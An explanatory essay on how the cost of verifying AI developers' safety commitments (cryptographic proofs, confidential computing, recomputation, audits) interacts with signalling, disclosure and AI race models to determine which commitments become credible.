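# How the cost of verification shapes which AI safety commitments become credible

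## What it means to verify a safety commitment

Safety commitments are public promises by AI developers about how they will build, test, deploy or hold back their systems. A company may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to keep certain filters running, or to stop training when a test result passes a set threshold. Customers, governments and rival firms have some reason to doubt such promises, because keeping them takes money and time, and most of the work happens in data centres that outsiders cannot see into. Verification is how an outsider finds out whether the developer has kept its promise. Researchers borrow terms from computer security and call the party that must show a statement is true the prover, and the party that checks it the verifier. Checking has its own costs, which help determine which safety commitments become credible. A commitment is credible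 when an outsider believes it despite knowing that the developer may have reasons to break it or to lie.

One example of a safety commitment is a developer's promise that the model it serves is the model it tested. If the developer changes the model after outside evaluators have examined it, their results may no longer hold, as the research organisation FAR.AI notes in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), its account of a meeting on AI verification. Customers would struggle to notice such a change because most of them reach commercial models through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes them as having almost no view of what runs behind it.

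### From a promise to a checkable statement

The promise is too vague to check as stated, because "the model" could mean the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the system responds) or the whole product around them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of providers that swap one model for another, defines a model by the probability P(*y* | *x*) it assigns to each possible answer *y* for any prompt *x*. The provider is honest if its answers to every prompt come from the named model's distribution, and otherwise it has made a substitution. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy (one with its numbers rounded to save memory), a version with extra training, or a model from another family.

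*API-TAIL* (2026), a later paper on detecting such swaps, describes two complications. A provider can route only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model, and then no single answer reveals the swap. Honest providers also use different serving software and different settings for how randomly the system picks its next word, so the same weights can produce different patterns of text. A usable promise therefore has to list the variations that count as honest.

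A checkable version of the promise would roughly require the evaluator to record a fingerprint of the weights on the day of the test, a short string that would change if any weight changed. For each answer, the developer would later show that the output came from the stated input, program and settings, run on weights that match the fingerprint. The developer would also say how many requests the claim covers, whether all of them or a random sample. If any of these items is missing, the developer can keep the promise literally while violating its intent. Even with fixed weights, a developer could rewrite the hidden instructions that precede each conversation or switch off a filter. If the evaluator tested the whole product, the fingerprint has to cover those instructions and filters too.

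The call for statements of this kind goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues from AI companies, universities and think tanks. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethics principles, but the paper objected that these bound nobody and gave outsiders little to assess. It noted that airline passengers rely on the technology, law and institutions behind airline safety, not on the manufacturer's publicity. It asked developers for verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely, and made ten recommendations, from outside audits to security features in AI chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the beginning of the field to this paper. Brundage has since returned to outside audits of the leading companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*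 (2026), written with Dreksler and colleagues.

Other common promises need the same rewriting.

| Promise | A version that someone could check |
|---|---|
| We will cap training compute | The weights with this fingerprint took fewer than X arithmetic operations to produce, counting every intermediate result that fed into them |
| Our safeguards stay on | Between these dates, every answer from this model passed through this filter before it reached a user |
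| The model passed its evaluation | The model with this fingerprint scored below Y on this test of dangerous abilities, using this code and these settings |
| We have paused | Between these dates, no computation on any chip we control went into training a model above this size |

A checkable claim can miss part of the promise it stands for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that a limit on operations or a test score may not capture the real aim, such as preventing harmful capabilities, and that the connection between the measure and the aim has to be established separately. A developer could comply with a compute cap and still train a more dangerous model by using better algorithms. Some promises have no adequate checkable version. Brundage and colleagues include among their sample claims a promise not to sell systems intended to cause harm,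 but inspecting a chip cannot reveal intent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) expects the same problem with some notions of a "safe" model, which may be impossible to define precisely enough for a machine to test.

### Past computations, absences and future conduct

Most technical verification tools check computations, so they can directly verify only that a particular computation took place in a particular way. For example, they can check that an output came from a particular set of weights, or that a model received a particular evaluation score. In both cases there is an input, a program and a result, so the verifier can ask for a proof, a signed record or a rerun.

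A pause is different because a training run that never happened leaves nothing to examine. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has some AI capability by using it, but it will struggle to show that no team on its territory is doing a certain kind of work. The developer therefore has to declare its data centres and what ran in them, the verifier checks those declarations, and both then look at what remains unexplained. This works better for computing power than for data or algorithms, because a chip can perform only a limited number of operations in a month. Suppose a data centre could have performed 100 units of computation in June, and the verifier confirms that 96 of them went to harmless work or were left idle. Any secret training run there used at most 4 units. Petrie and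 colleagues call this method compute accounting.

The sum covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues therefore split the problem into checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Cryptographic methods cannot find a secret warehouse full of chips, so Baker and colleagues look to whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, though they admit that it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. Some promises that seem to be about ordinary computations also require proof that something did not happen. Proof that a filter screened every answer in the log does not show that it screened every answer given, because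 somebody may have kept some answers out of the log.

Nearly all the sample claims in Brundage and colleagues are promises about the future that begin with "We will", but the paper defines an audit as an assessment of present or past behaviour. If a developer promises to keep safeguards on for a year, a verifier can return during the year to check the months that have passed, and the prospect of the next visit may deter a breach. But a visit uncovers a breach only after it has happened, which helps little if the developer has meanwhile released the weights to the public and cannot recall them.

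A developer's incentives and the limits on what it can do are also evidence about its future conduct. Brundage and colleagues point to legal structures that change a company's duties to its shareholders, and so its incentives. Petrie and colleagues propose limiting what the owner of AI chips can do, using a guard processor sealed in with each chip. The owner could lock the chips into a set of rules for a fixed period, with no power to lift the rules early. Other parties could then check a promise about next year by confirming how the chips are configured today. The lock would bind only those chips and only until it expired, although owners could agree to renew it some time in advance so that others had warning if they decided not to. The hardware was still a proposal when they wrote.

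### The tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, the fingerprint in the earlier example, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same string. A cryptographic commitment uses such a fingerprint to fix data that its owner may reveal later. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, so that the owner cannot later reveal different data in its place. A developer can therefore publish a commitment to its weights or training data on a given date without disclosing them, but the commitment does not show that the developer ever used them.

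A zero-knowledge proof supplies that missing link by convincing the verifier that a computation ran as stated without revealing its secret inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how the prover first rewrites the computation as many algebraic constraints over a finite set of numbers, such as the integers modulo a prime. Multiplying two matrices becomes many small multiply-and-add constraints, and steps that are not simple arithmetic become lookups in a table. The prover then shows that it knows intermediate values that satisfy every constraint, without revealing them. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, but no prover has a practical way to convince it of a false one. When the weights in the proof match a published cryptographic commitment, even a customer with only API access can confirm which model produced an answer. Producing the proof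 takes much more computation than producing the answer.

Confidential computing relies on hardware, whereas zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics. The computation runs inside a protected area of a chip that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The chip issues an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded, and the verifier checks that the statement matches the software it expected. The verifier has to trust the company that designed the chip and manages the signing keys. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the protection is also usually limited against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. Confidential computing is already used between parties that want to keep secrets from each other. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic, in which the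 participants inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations.

Recomputation is the simplest technical method. The developer hands over a record of what it ran, and a verifier reruns all or part of it on trusted machines to check that the results match. Even when the record is accurate, the results may differ slightly, because AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different total. The verifier must either remove this variation or decide how much to accept. The trusted machines also need the developer's code and weights, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this requirement as the method's major drawback.

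In a human audit, people from outside the company examine documents, systems and staff under an agreement that gives them privileged access. Some auditors visit, while others, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with almost the same access as employees. Auditors can investigate questions that no one has managed to write as a computation, such as whether a safety team had the authority to delay a release. Their conclusions depend on their judgement and on what the company lets them see. They also remember what they have seen, whereas the parties can inspect a checking program line by line to check that it reveals only the result.

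### What a check costs, and who pays

The most visible burden of verification is computing overhead, the extra work that a check adds to a task. In zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing, the prover's machines do this work, and in recomputation, whoever runs the second copy does it. A developer that sells access to its models can recover some of the expense by charging more. Checks can also add latency, which means users wait longer for an answer. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) argues that how much overhead and latency people will tolerate depends on the use, since a customer with a great deal at stake may accept a check that adds a lot of computation and delay, while a consumer service that has to reply at once may not.

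Who pays for inspectors, sensors and secure buildings is a separate question, and often an unsettled one. Brundage and colleagues listed the audited companies, the large firms in the industry and taxpayers as possible funders of audits, but did not choose among them. Each option has drawbacks. An auditor who depends on the developer's fees may go easy on the developer, and public funding would make taxpayers cover costs created by a private business.

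The developer's own staff do most of the engineering work that verification requires. They have to log inputs and outputs securely, make results repeatable and fit the checks into software that changes constantly. Often they are the same people who would otherwise be improving the product.

Some verification tools need years of development before anyone can use them at scale. Research funders and chip makers pay for that work, and everyone who wants an agreement in the meantime has to wait. Harack and colleagues think that verifying rules on AI work in data centres could become possible within a few years of serious effort. For chip-based checks between states, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never.

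The last cost of verification is that it can expose secrets. A developer risks revealing its weights, its code and the location of its chips, any of which a competitor or hostile state might want. Similar fears have hindered arms control. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security apparatus worked, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol partly because inspectors might have picked up trade secrets from civilian laboratories. Verifiers also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that sees the questions beforehand can train its model to pass them, as Harack notes.

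A verifier can often reduce one of these burdens only by increasing another. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights hidden but requires far more computation than an on-site audit, which reveals a great deal to the auditor.

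## What signalling and disclosure theory predict

Two economic theories, signalling and disclosure, explain how a party with a reason to lie can still persuade others that it is telling the truth, and both apply to safety commitments. In signalling theory, an action persuades because it would cost a dishonest party more than an honest one. Disclosure theory deals with evidence that a dishonest party cannot produce at all, so the cost of producing it only discourages honest parties from coming forward.

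### How a signal separates honest from dishonest senders

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the standard signalling model. An employer cannot see how productive job applicants are, but can see how much education they have. In Spence's numerical example, weaker applicants are worth 1 to the employer and stronger applicants are worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive in the example, but *y* units of it cost weaker applicants *y* in money and effort, and stronger applicants only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *k*, and 1 to everyone else.

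Reaching the threshold raises any applicant's wage by 1. Weaker applicants won't reach it if their cost, *k*, is above 1, and stronger applicants will if theirs, *k*/2, is below 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the two groups perfectly. At a threshold of 1.5, for instance, the education would cost a weaker applicant 1.5, which is more than the gain of 1, and a stronger one 0.75, which is less. In general, a signal separates honest from dishonest senders when sending it costs honest senders less than they would gain from being believed and costs dishonest senders more.

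An AI developer could send such a signal by inviting outside experts to attack its safeguards for a month and publish whatever they find. Any developer that does this spends some staff time, and one with weak safeguards also loses the customers who leave after reading the results. If the trust gained from the invitation is worth more than the staff time but less than the staff time and lost customers combined, only developers with sound safeguards will send the signal.

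The employer can learn from education in Spence's example only because it costs weaker applicants more than stronger ones. If it cost everyone the same, either everybody would get it (at a cost of 0.75, for instance) or nobody would (at 1.5), and the employer would learn nothing. Spending more does not make the signal more convincing either. With a threshold of 1.9, stronger applicants use up 0.95 of their gain of 1, but the employer learns no more than it would with a threshold of 1.1. Signalling can even leave both groups worse off than if nobody did it. If one applicant in five is weak and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average of 1.8. With a threshold of 1.1, stronger applicants keep 1.45 after paying for their education, and weaker ones get 1.

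In biology, the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975, holds that animal signals such as elaborate plumage are honest because they are costly to produce. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call this idea erroneous and review how it nevertheless became the leading explanation. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, explain that in later models the potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest, and honest animals may bear little or no cost. The amount a company spends on safety therefore does not prove much by itself. An outsider would also need to know whether a careless company would have found the same spending worthwhile.

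Costs can also change over time. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, study what happens when AI reduces the mental effort needed for tasks such as writing an apology. If the dishonest sender's cost falls to the honest sender's level, the signal no longer distinguishes them. If both costs halve, some difference remains, but receivers have to ask for more. In Spence's example, the threshold would have to rise to between 2 and 4. By the same reasoning, a long and careful-looking safety report is weaker evidence of effort now that any developer can have a model draft one.

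### Tied hands and sunk costs

Spence's applicants signal traits they already have, whereas a safety commitment concerns what a developer will do. Political scientists have studied commitments about future conduct because states make threats and promises that they may later regret. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their word believable. Leaders tie their hands when they expose themselves to a penalty, such as the anger of voters at home, that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they spend money in advance, for example by mobilising troops, that they cannot recover whatever they do next.

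A developer ties its hands when it publicly promises outside testing before every release, because customers and journalists would hold a breach against it. Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model is closer to a sunk cost. According to the Indian news outlet NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had an early version in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chose not to release it for fear of setting off a race. Anthropic lost its lead in the market by waiting, and nothing it did later could undo that loss. Outsiders could still interpret the delay differently, since companies also hold back products that are not ready.

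Many real actions both cost money now and change incentives later. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money at once and improves the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive later. Leaders never bluff in models with only one of these effects, but they sometimes can in Slantchev's model, which combines them. A developer that builds a tamper-resistant logging system is in a similar position, because it spends money now and makes its own future breaches easier to spot.

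In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2021) adds installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two mechanisms. Senders incur installment costs later, whatever they do, as with the upkeep of a military base abroad. They incur reducible costs up front but can recover part of them by doing what they said they would. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

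| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does conduct change the bill? | Examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a breach triggers it | Public promises to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At once | No | Licensing and registration of algorithms, test facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
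| Reducible | At once | Yes, good conduct recovers some of it | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because the sender bears sunk costs even if it keeps its word. The distinction matters for safety commitments because a cost that falls on honest and dishonest developers alike gives neither a reason to behave well afterwards.

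Patell and Guest (2026) make this argument formally in *Demonstrating Restraint*. In their model, a state is about to gain overwhelming power through AI and wants its rivals to believe that it will leave them alone. If they doubt it, they will attack first. The state may be restrained or aggressive, and the rivals cannot tell which. Suppose a war would cost the state *w*, and an aggressive state would gain *V* by later turning on its rivals. A restrained state will accept sunk costs of up to *w* to avoid the war, but an aggressive state will accept up to *w* + *V*, because peace also lets it attack later. As sunk costs rise, they deter the restrained state before the aggressive one, so they cannot show rivals which type they face. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

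The same problem can arise among developers. Suppose that public trust is worth 10 to any developer, and a cheat saves another 4 by secretly skipping the safety work it promised. An honest developer, which would do the work anyway, will spend up to 10 to win trust, and the cheat will spend up to 14. Sunk costs can still separate honest developers from cheats if trust is worth more to the honest ones, perhaps because they expect to stay in business longer and cheats expect to be caught. Wojtowicz and DeDeo show that a difference in benefits can sustain a signal, just as a difference in costs can.

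Tied hands work differently in Patell and Guest's model. If breaking the promise brings a penalty of at least *V*, even an aggressive state keeps its word. Both kinds of state make the promise and keep it, so rivals never learn which kind they face, and they do not need to. Similarly, outsiders can rely on a safety commitment from a developer whose motives they doubt, provided that the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating and somebody would notice the breach. The second condition often fails. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) note in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that contracts leave things out partly because an enforcer cannot observe some actions, or cannot verify them at reasonable cost. Most penalties therefore deter cheating only if someone can verify a breach.

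Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties that carry over to companies. A penalty that looks large today may look small beside the profits from a much more capable system. Intentions can also change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things. In their model, rivals hold back only if the chance of a restrained state turning aggressive is below the harm from war divided by the harm from being overrun. If being overrun is 20 times as harmful as war, that chance must be below 5%.

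Patell and Guest's more speculative remedies put something valuable at risk for as long as the promise lasts. For example, a state could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. They count such reducible costs among the more promising signals, but concede that it may be politically impossible to put enough at risk to deter an aggressive state.

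Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, questions the emphasis on promises. Every company would like the benefits of making a promise without having to keep it, so asking for promises invites a contest over loopholes. Rosenstock would consider anything observable that tends to go with good conduct, including by-products of ordinary work that nobody intended as a signal. A statement of ethical principles may sincerely report the company's intentions and still be useless for predicting what it will do. This is a fair warning against treating every announcement as tied hands, but by-products cannot settle specific questions, such as whether a developer stayed under a compute cap.

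### Why a proof differs from a costly signal

CSET classes sustained verification as an installment cost, which suggests that the expense is part of what makes it convincing. That is true of some checks, but a zero-knowledge proof is convincing because a dishonest prover has no practical way to produce a valid one. Economists call this hard evidence. In the condition drawn from Spence, the dishonest party's cost becomes practically infinite and always exceeds the gain from being believed, so the only remaining requirement is that the honest party's cost be less than that gain.

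Technology that lowers costs can therefore make a signal uninformative but a proof worth using. Suppose that winning trust is worth 10, and that a signal costs honest developers 8 and dishonest ones 12. Only honest developers send it. If new tools cut these costs to 2 and 3, everyone sends the signal, so it no longer distinguishes honest developers from dishonest ones. Suppose instead that a proof costs honest developers 12 and that dishonest ones cannot produce it at all. Nobody uses the proof, because it costs more than the trust is worth. If the cost falls to 2, honest developers start to use it, while dishonest ones still cannot.

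The same logic applies to subsidies. If a government pays for a developer's test facility, the building no longer shows that the developer was willing to spend its own money on safety, although the tests may still be useful. Proofs, however, are just as convincing when a government has paid for better proof software.

Rosenstock treats costliness and "unfakeability" as two views of the same thing, since either can keep cheats from copying an honest signal. A Thomson's gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, and a slow gazelle cannot easily copy the leap. Harmless frogs, however, do copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. Rosenstock is right that the difference is one of degree, but it matters in practice. If a signal is reliable because it costs cheats more than honest signallers, anyone who reduces the cost of the check has to preserve that difference.

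The tools for checking AI developers fall at different points along this scale. Zero-knowledge proofs are close to the hard end. Attestation is softer because it is vulnerable to physical attack. It is convincing when such an attack would cost more than the developer could gain by cheating, so it becomes less convincing as the stakes rise. Audits are softer too, since a company can hide documents and coach its staff. Making any of these checks cheaper helps only if deceiving the verifier remains as difficult as before.

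### Unravelling, and the cost that stops it

If honest developers can prove that they keep their promises, outsiders can also learn something from those that offer no proof. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed that when proof is free and buyers know that sellers have it, sellers end up revealing almost everything, even if no law requires it. Economists call this unravelling.

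Suppose the quality of developers' safety work is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each developer knows its own quality and can prove it, and customers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody offers proof, customers pay everyone the average, 0.5. Developers above 0.5 are then underpaid, so they offer proof. The remaining developers average 0.25, so those above 0.25 offer proof too, and the average of the rest falls to 0.125. This continues until only the very worst developers, who have nothing to gain from proof, stay silent.

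Boyan Jovanovic, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), and Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), showed that a cost of disclosure stops the process partway. Verrecchia was thinking of the harm to a company when its disclosures help competitors, which is also one of the main costs for an AI developer. Suppose proof costs *c*, and a developer of quality *t* is indifferent between proving its quality and staying silent. If a developer at *t* proves its quality, it receives *t* − *c*. The silent developers are spread evenly between 0 and *t*, so customers pay them *t*/2. These amounts are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so every developer above 2*c* discloses.

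| Cost of a proof | Developers that prove their quality | Average quality of the silent | Spending on proofs, averaged over all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| above 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 0 |

Above a cost of 0.5, even the best developer would rather accept the average payment than pay for a proof. Every developer then stays silent, so customers learn nothing from silence. At a cost of 0.1, customers can infer that a silent developer's quality is below 0.2, and at 0.01, that it is below 0.02. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of low quality when proof is cheaper.

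The same holds for promises that a developer either keeps or breaks. Suppose that 80 developers out of 100 keep a promise and 20 break it. If proof is so expensive that only 8 of the 80 provide it, 92 developers are silent, and the chance that a silent developer has broken the promise is 22%, barely above the 20% an outsider would have assumed at the start. If proof is cheap and 76 of the 80 provide it, only 24 are silent, and the chance rises to 83%. Cheaper proof can therefore damage a silent developer's reputation even if its conduct has not changed.

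The last column of the table shows that cheaper proofs can raise total spending. When the cost falls from 0.4 to 0.25, average spending rises by more than half because many more developers buy proofs. In this simple model the spending is wasted, since customers pay 0.5 on average regardless and the proofs only shift money from worse developers to better ones. Jovanovic concluded that sellers may disclose more than is good for society. Safety proofs have a better justification if people act on them, for example by refusing to use a dangerous model. They can also encourage better work, because a developer that expects to prove its quality is paid for every improvement, while one that expects to stay silent gains nothing until it nears the threshold.

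### Where the models may fail for AI developers

These models have one sender and one receiver, whereas customers, regulators, rivals, staff and foreign governments all watch AI developers. Rosenstock notes that different receivers can read the same signal differently. CSET cites the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", which signals a commitment to certain values but may alienate partners who do not share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Patell and Guest worry that if the Pentagon rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons to reassure other countries, those countries might conclude that it knew of alarming new AI capabilities. For a developer, the cost *c* therefore depends partly on who else sees the evidence.

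Disclosure models also assume that everyone agrees on what quality is and that the sender knows its own. Neither assumption is safe for AI. A developer that has never tested a model for a dangerous ability has no result to disclose, and outsiders may not be able to tell it from a developer that is hiding a bad one. Its silence is then easier to excuse, which gives it a reason not to run the test. Safety also has many parts. Rosenstock describes how companies publicise a product's good score on one measure and omit its poor score on a related one. A developer could similarly prove the claims that are easy to prove and stay silent on the rest, and customers would have to notice which proofs were missing. Once companies are rewarded for a score, they also have a reason to improve it without improving safety. Rosenstock compares this to the colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people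 to breed cobras.

Unravelling depends above all on receivers being suspicious of silence. Suppose half of the customers in the example ignore silence and keep paying silent developers the overall average of 0.5. If proofs cost 0.1, the share of developers that disclose falls from 80% to 53%. Even if proofs were free, the worst third of developers would stay silent. Cheaper cryptography cannot make them disclose, but a large buyer or a regulator could by refusing to deal with silent developers.

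Receivers may also have little chance to learn from experience. In Spence's model, the employer finds out after hiring how productive people are and corrects its beliefs about what education means. A customer who trusts a developer's safety promise may never find out whether the developer kept it, and the first sign of a breach could be a serious accident, which is too late to be useful. Reputation may help developers, however. Spence left it out of the model because he assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and that signalling costs take its place. The leading AI developers are few and constantly in view, so a record of keeping promises could make their next promise more believable without any new expense, as long as somebody can check the record.

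## How competition and inspection change what a developer can afford

Verifying its safety commitments puts a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors don't verify theirs, but not if they all bear the same overhead. Suppose two developers each have enough chips for 100 units of work a month, and a check increases the computing each unit needs by 10%. If only one developer runs the check, it completes about 91 units a month while its rival completes 100. If both run it, both complete about 91, so each gets less done but neither falls behind the other.

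Verification overhead slightly changes developers' competitive positions, even among those who face the same requirements. A team that keeps secure logs takes up a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's, and some chips may run the checks faster than others. Developers who aren't subject to the requirements, such as those in another country, avoid this overhead and gain an advantage over those who are.

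### Why developers in a race cut safety

*To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which careful developers pay a cost that careless ones avoid, and also move more slowly. Careless developers risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams could give up in such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care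 who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose that level, or complete safety if the figure is 1 or more. When *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while with five teams it is 80%.

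Since all the teams choose the same safety level, the most capable one wins, as it would have if all had chosen complete safety. The teams have accepted a high risk of disaster without improving their chances of winning. If they all agreed to stay at complete safety, none would lose its place in the race, but any team could gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so the others would want a way to check. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements but don't model how anyone would enforce them.

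Their formulas also show that the danger depends on what the teams know about each other. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

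In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but real developers know something about their own systems. If they also learn their rivals' capabilities, the risk stays the same in the two rows with full enmity and falls in the other two. The risk can also rise if enmity is high and capability matters more than it does in the table. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, so the risk is higher when the race is close. On this model, a scheme that verifies safety work could therefore do harm if it revealed bitter rivals' capabilities to each other.

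A more recent model gives a stronger reason for openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) on two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The result probably differs from that of *Racing to the Precipice* because teams in the earlier model choose their safety level only once, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint or respond when it rushes. Firms that choose their speed continually can respond to what they see, and a firm that cannot see its rival's progress has to worry that the rival is pulling ahead.

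Both models assume that being first is very valuable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing believe and that racing provokes opponents to race too. If it is right, developers can accept more overhead than the race models imply. People may still neglect safety, however. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that paid more immediately but built up a private risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The paper attributes unsafe choices partly to fear of falling behind and to the opponent's choices, not only to participants' appetite for risk. These findings may not carry over to company boards, whose decisions differ greatly from a laboratory game.

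### What makes cooperation affordable

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. The first is confidence that others will cooperate (high trust). The other four are that developers would gain a lot if everyone cooperated (shared upside), lose a lot if nobody did (shared downside), lose little by cooperating when others don't (low exposure), and gain little by cheating when others cooperate (low advantage).

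An invented example shows how the cost of verification can discourage care. Suppose two developers each get 6 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 5. A developer then does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is more than two-thirds. Now suppose verification adds an overhead that hurts only a developer that bears it alone, so that a careful developer facing a careless one gets −2. The threshold rises to 80%. Verification can also make cooperation easier, because a developer that can check its rival has better grounds for trust, and one that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating. Whether a check helps on balance depends on whether these benefits outweigh its cost.

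Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting exaggerated beliefs about how much developers' interests conflict. This doesn't require cryptography, but it cannot replace checks when developers are really tempted to cheat.

### Overhead as lost time

Developers in a race care about time, so it helps to express the added cost of a check as a delay. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If a check multiplies a developer's costs by *k*, the developer can offer the same performance at the old price once costs have fallen by a factor of *k*, which takes ln *k* / ln 13 years at that rate.

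| Overhead | *k* | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 4 days |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 weeks |
| 34% | 1.34 | 6 weeks |
| 100% | 2 | 14 weeks |
| 10 times the cost | 10 | 11 months |
| 250 times the cost | 250 | 2 years and 2 months |

Anthropic has accepted delays in the middle of this range. In November 2026, Amodei said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called this "very substantial" when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. By the formula, six weeks is an overhead of about 34%, and 14 days is about 10%.

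The conversion leaves out a lot, most importantly that rivals' costs fall just as fast. After two weeks, a developer with a 10% overhead can match its own old price, but a rival without the check is still about 9% cheaper, and will remain so however long the developer waits. The table shows how far behind a developer stays while it alone runs the check.

The gap can also widen. The formula assumes that the check makes each answer more expensive but doesn't slow research. If every research step also took 10% longer, the developer would fall about another month behind each year. The formula also omits latency, which falling prices can't offset.

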